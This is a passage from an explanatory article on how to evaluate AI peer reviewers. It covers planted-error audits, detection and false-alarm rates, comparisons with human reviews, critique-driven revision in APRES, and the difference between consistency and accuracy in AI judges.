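| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 30.8% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31.6% | 44.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 37.4% | 42.5% |

Reviewer2 was ahead every time, but its lead shrank from 31 points to 13 or 5. The main results use Gemini, which rejected few flaws. A lenient checker favours a reviewer that makes many points, because each point the checker accepts is added to the list of flaws and credited to the reviewer. Replacing Gemini's judgments with those of human experts also shifted the results towards the human reviews.

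### Accepted and rejected papers

Phan and colleagues also compared each reviewer's results on accepted and rejected papers. The share of critical flaws that human reviews found was 4.9 percentage points higher in rejected papers, while their claims about novelty had more support in accepted ones. For the five AI systems, the only significant difference between accepted and rejected papers was in how well DeepReview put serious flaws before minor ones. The team concluded that AI reviewers apply largely the same standard regardless of a paper's merit.

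That conclusion is too strong. The human reviews helped decide which papers were accepted, so they were likely to correlate with those decisions. Reviewer2's gap in critical flaws was larger than the humans', at 5.8 points, but it wasn't statistically significant, partly because Reviewer2's results varied about twice as much from paper to paper. If each human figure averages several reviews, the averaging gave the humans an advantage in this test unrelated to their judgment.

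Comparing an evaluator's verdicts on accepted and rejected papers, as *Style over Substance* did, is a better test of whether it recognises good papers than comparing the share of each paper's flaws that it finds. A perfect reviewer would find 100% of the flaws in both good and bad papers, so finding the same share in both isn't a defect.

### Planted errors

A tester who plants an error knows it is there, even if no human critic would notice it. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The papers were too recent to be in the AI models' training data.

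The team made four copies of each paper. One was clean, and the other three normally contained four errors each: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a more general kind. A language model proposed each change. A program then checked that the original passage occurred only once and that the altered paper still compiled. The errors had three levels of severity, and these examples come from the lowest and highest:

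| Type | Subtle error | Blatant error |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A cited result of 14.3% becomes 16.5% | A cited upper limit becomes a lower limit |
| Number | The abstract gives 0.35 where the body gives 0.34 | 14 galaxies become 140 in the abstract |
| Mathematics | One term has the wrong sign | An equation adds a mass to quantities without units |
| General | "Affect" replaces "effect" | The abstract contradicts the body about how fast computing costs grow |

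Twelve AI reviewers read the papers. Some were ordinary chatbots given a one-sentence request for a referee report, while others had a detailed prompt of almost 6,000 words. The team also tested its own system, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies, fetches cited papers and checks calculations with code.

| Reviewer | Caught, astrophysics | Caught, machine learning | False alarms, astrophysics | False alarms, machine learning |
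|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

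The false-alarm columns give the share of a reviewer's criticisms of the clean copies that were clearly false.

The detailed prompt helped most reviewers, but it also told them to look for the kinds of error that the team had planted, a hint that reviewers of ordinary papers don't get. In a further test, a prompt of only 471 words that named the four kinds of error raised GPT-5.5's detection rate to 68.9% in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning. These rates were statistically indistinguishable from Skepthical's, but GPT-5.5's false alarms rose to 17% and 21%.

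Citation errors were the hardest to catch. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 47% of them, and no other reviewer caught more than 27%. Claude Code, an AI agent, could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. In machine learning, several reviewers that relied on memory did about as well as Skepthical, probably because the models had memorized more of that literature.

A model trained on human reviews can still miss most errors. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model fine-tuned on about 79,000 conference reviews, caught 1.1% of the errors in astrophysics and 1.7% in machine learning, the field it was trained on. Its size may explain the low rates as much as its training does.

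Two good reviewers can also catch different errors. Skepthical caught 80% of the numerical errors in astrophysics and Claude Code with the detailed prompt caught 91%, but the errors they caught were almost uncorrelated. If their misses were independent, the two together would catch about 98% of the errors (1 − 0.20 × 0.09). A developer who measured only how similar the two reviewers were would miss this benefit.

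### Judging criticisms that have no answer key

False alarms are harder to measure than missed errors. A clean copy has no planted errors but may contain its authors' own mistakes, so a criticism of it isn't necessarily false. Zubeldia and colleagues used AI judges, code and mathematical software to decide which criticisms were false. Mathematical criticisms were the least reliable. Among the stronger reviewers, 30% of mathematical criticisms were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general criticisms.

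The AI judges' answers correlated at 0.90 to 0.93 when they decided whether a review had caught a planted error, but at 0.32 to 0.58 when they decided whether a general criticism of a clean copy was real. Part of the drop may be because they rejected few of these criticisms, which makes the correlation sensitive to a small number of disagreements. The second task was also harder because the judges had no list of errors to consult.

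Both sets of correlations measure how much the judges agreed with each other, not how often they were right. To check accuracy, one team member judged the reviews of one astrophysics paper without seeing the AI judges' decisions, and agreed with them on 127 of 132 decisions about planted errors. Nobody similarly checked the decisions about false alarms, so the detection rates are more trustworthy than the false-alarm rates.

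The audit had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether the AI systems were better than people. Reviewers in the BMJ experiment found about 30% of the major planted errors, but those errors and papers were very different from the audit's. The audit also covers only errors that someone can locate and define, so it doesn't test whether an evaluator can recognise an unimportant result, a missing experiment or an old idea.

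Conferences already use AI reviewers despite these gaps. AAAI-26, an AI conference with about 31,000 submissions, gave every paper in its main track an AI review. Its organisers tested their system with planted errors, but only in machine learning papers.

### Whether the critique improves the work

A critique can also be judged by what happens when someone acts on it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, built a system that reviews and rewrites papers in two stages:

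1. One model proposes criteria for judging papers, and another scores papers on them. The system searches for the criteria whose scores best predict how often other researchers will cite a paper.
2. A model reviews a new paper using those criteria, and another revises the text in response. The system repeats this and keeps the version with the highest score.

Human experts preferred the revised papers to the originals 79% of the time. The whole process therefore seems to have improved the papers, but a good rewriter might have improved them without the critiques. To measure how much the critiques contributed, a tester could give the same rewriter an AI critique, a human critique or no critique, then ask readers to compare the results without knowing which was which.

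Counting revisions isn't enough to test an AI evaluator. Zhao and colleagues cite a trial at NeurIPS 2024 in which 70% of surveyed authors revised their papers after using an AI checklist assistant. But authors can revise a paper without improving it, or make a change only to satisfy the checklist.

This test also favours criticisms that are easy to act on. APRES told the rewriter not to change experimental results, so it could improve an unclear explanation but couldn't repair a badly designed experiment. A critique that correctly identifies a fatal flaw might lead to no improvement, while better writing could make the flawed paper more convincing.

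The approach suits AI answers better, because a model can replace the whole answer. In the day-trip example, a critique that mentions the museum's closing day should lead to a plan with a different museum. A tester could plant an error like this one, give the critique to a rewriter, and check whether the new version fixes the error without adding others. This would measure the critique's usefulness without depending entirely on readers' preferences.

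### Why consistency is not accuracy

Verdicts can be consistent without being accurate, though developers sometimes treat consistency as a sign of good judgment. Zhao and colleagues repeated the design of the NeurIPS experiments with AI committees and found them more consistent than human ones. But two committees built from the same model share its biases, which raise agreement without improving accuracy, as shared biases do among human critics.

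Suppose that the true quality of papers has a variance of 1. A model's scores also reflect preferences that have nothing to do with quality, which add another 1, and random variation between runs, which adds 0.2. A human committee has no shared preferences in this example, but its average score contains more noise, with a variance of 0.5:

| | AI committee | Human committee |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two committees | (1 + 1) / 2.2 = 0.91 | 1 / 1.5 = 0.67 |
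| Correlation with true quality | 1 / √2.2 = 0.67 | 1 / √1.5 = 0.82 |

The AI committees are much more consistent, but the human committee is more accurate. With smaller preferences, the AI committees could also be more accurate, so a developer has to measure accuracy separately from consistency.

Using models from several companies doesn't fully solve the problem. *LitReview Arena* (2026) found that AI judges agreed with each other where they disagreed with experts. Zubeldia and colleagues used judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in their audit, and found no sign that the judges favoured reviews by their own company's models. But the team points out that comparing the judges with each other can't reveal a preference that all three share.

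The human check found a possible example of leniency shared by the AI judges. In all five disagreements, the AI judges credited a review with catching an error and the human did not. If mistakes were equally likely in both directions, all five would point the same way only 6% of the time. The effect was small (the detection rate was 34.8% according to the AI judges and 31.1% according to the human), and the human could have been too strict. Still, the AI judges' high agreement with each other did not reveal this possible leniency.
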